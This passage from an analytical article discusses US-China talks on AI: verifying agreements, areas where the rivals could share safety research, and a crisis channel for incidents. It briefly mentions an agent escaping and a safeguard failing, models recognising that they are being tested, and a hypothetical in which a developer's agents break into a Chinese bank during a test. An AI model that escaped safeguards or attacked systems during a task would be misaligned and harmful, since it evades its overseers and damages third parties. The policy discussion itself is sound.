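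Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the verification technologies. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are somewhat more hopeful about the near term because physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. But inspections are the form of verification governments like least. Washington and Beijing would have to admit more inspectors if they wanted a limit soon, or wait for better devices.

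None of these methods would do much to verify the promise on military decisions. The software in a weapon can run on a few chips, and an officer who approves every recommendation within a second is still formally involved. Each government would have to rely on the other's fear of losing control of its own forces.

### What rivals can study together

Safety research can help a competitor, so it matters what the two sides share. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They find that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

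Verification is a natural choice because a monitoring device is useless unless both sides trust it. If American and Chinese engineers design one together, each side can check it for back doors without having to show the other a model. They could begin years before their governments agree on a limit, so working devices would be ready sooner.

Some parts of the exchange on testing that Bessent wants would be safe and others risky. The two countries could compare how many times to repeat a test, or how to tell when a model has recognised that it is being tested, and reveal very little. Sharing test material would be riskier, because a developer could train a model on hard hacking tasks to make it better at hacking, and detailed results on biological weapons could point people to the most dangerous models. Incident reports would likewise need care. A government could describe how an agent escaped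 and which safeguard failed, but leave out any software flaw that the victim had not yet fixed.

### Is a modest channel worth having?

Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argued that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" and was unnecessary. She argued that Trump and Xi only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Analysts told CBS News that working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

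A channel between the two governments might help after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. If several hundred agents from an American developer broke into a Chinese bank during a test, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might well think it was deliberate. A prompt message from Washington, with technical details they could check, might prevent retaliation. The channel would cost almost nothing, and it would be useful in that case even if the two countries agreed on nothing else about AI.

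The opposing case is that the talks replace action. Trump and Xi agreed in May to talk, in September to set up a channel and in November to have guardrails, and each time they left the details for later. A CNN analysis, retold by the Greek news site Newsbomb (2026), said a major agreement could include limits on AI development or transparency between the two countries' industries. The leaders have agreed to neither, but they can still point to the talks when voters or other governments ask what they are doing about AI.

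It is hard to show that the talks have displaced other action on AI safety so far, since Trump opposed slowing down before they began. How he and Congress treat domestic rules would be better evidence. If the administration asked for a law requiring developers to report incidents, the talks would have led to action at home, and American officials would also have incident reports to share with China. If the administration or Congress cited the talks as a reason to reject such a law, the critics would be right that the talks displace domestic action.

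Named contacts, test messages and a shared definition of an incident would show that officials intend to use the channel. The first genuine warning would be much stronger evidence, particularly if a government sent it before the news was public and even though it was embarrassing. Governments can leave a hotline unanswered when relations are bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

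Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trade will probably take up most of their time. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Xi's team must "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop further export controls. The summit is also the leaders' next chance to say what the joint guardrails are. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its expiry will be a harder test than the summit. If the truce collapses and the two governments still warn each other about AI incidents, that will show the channel for those warnings does not depend on the two presidents' friendship.
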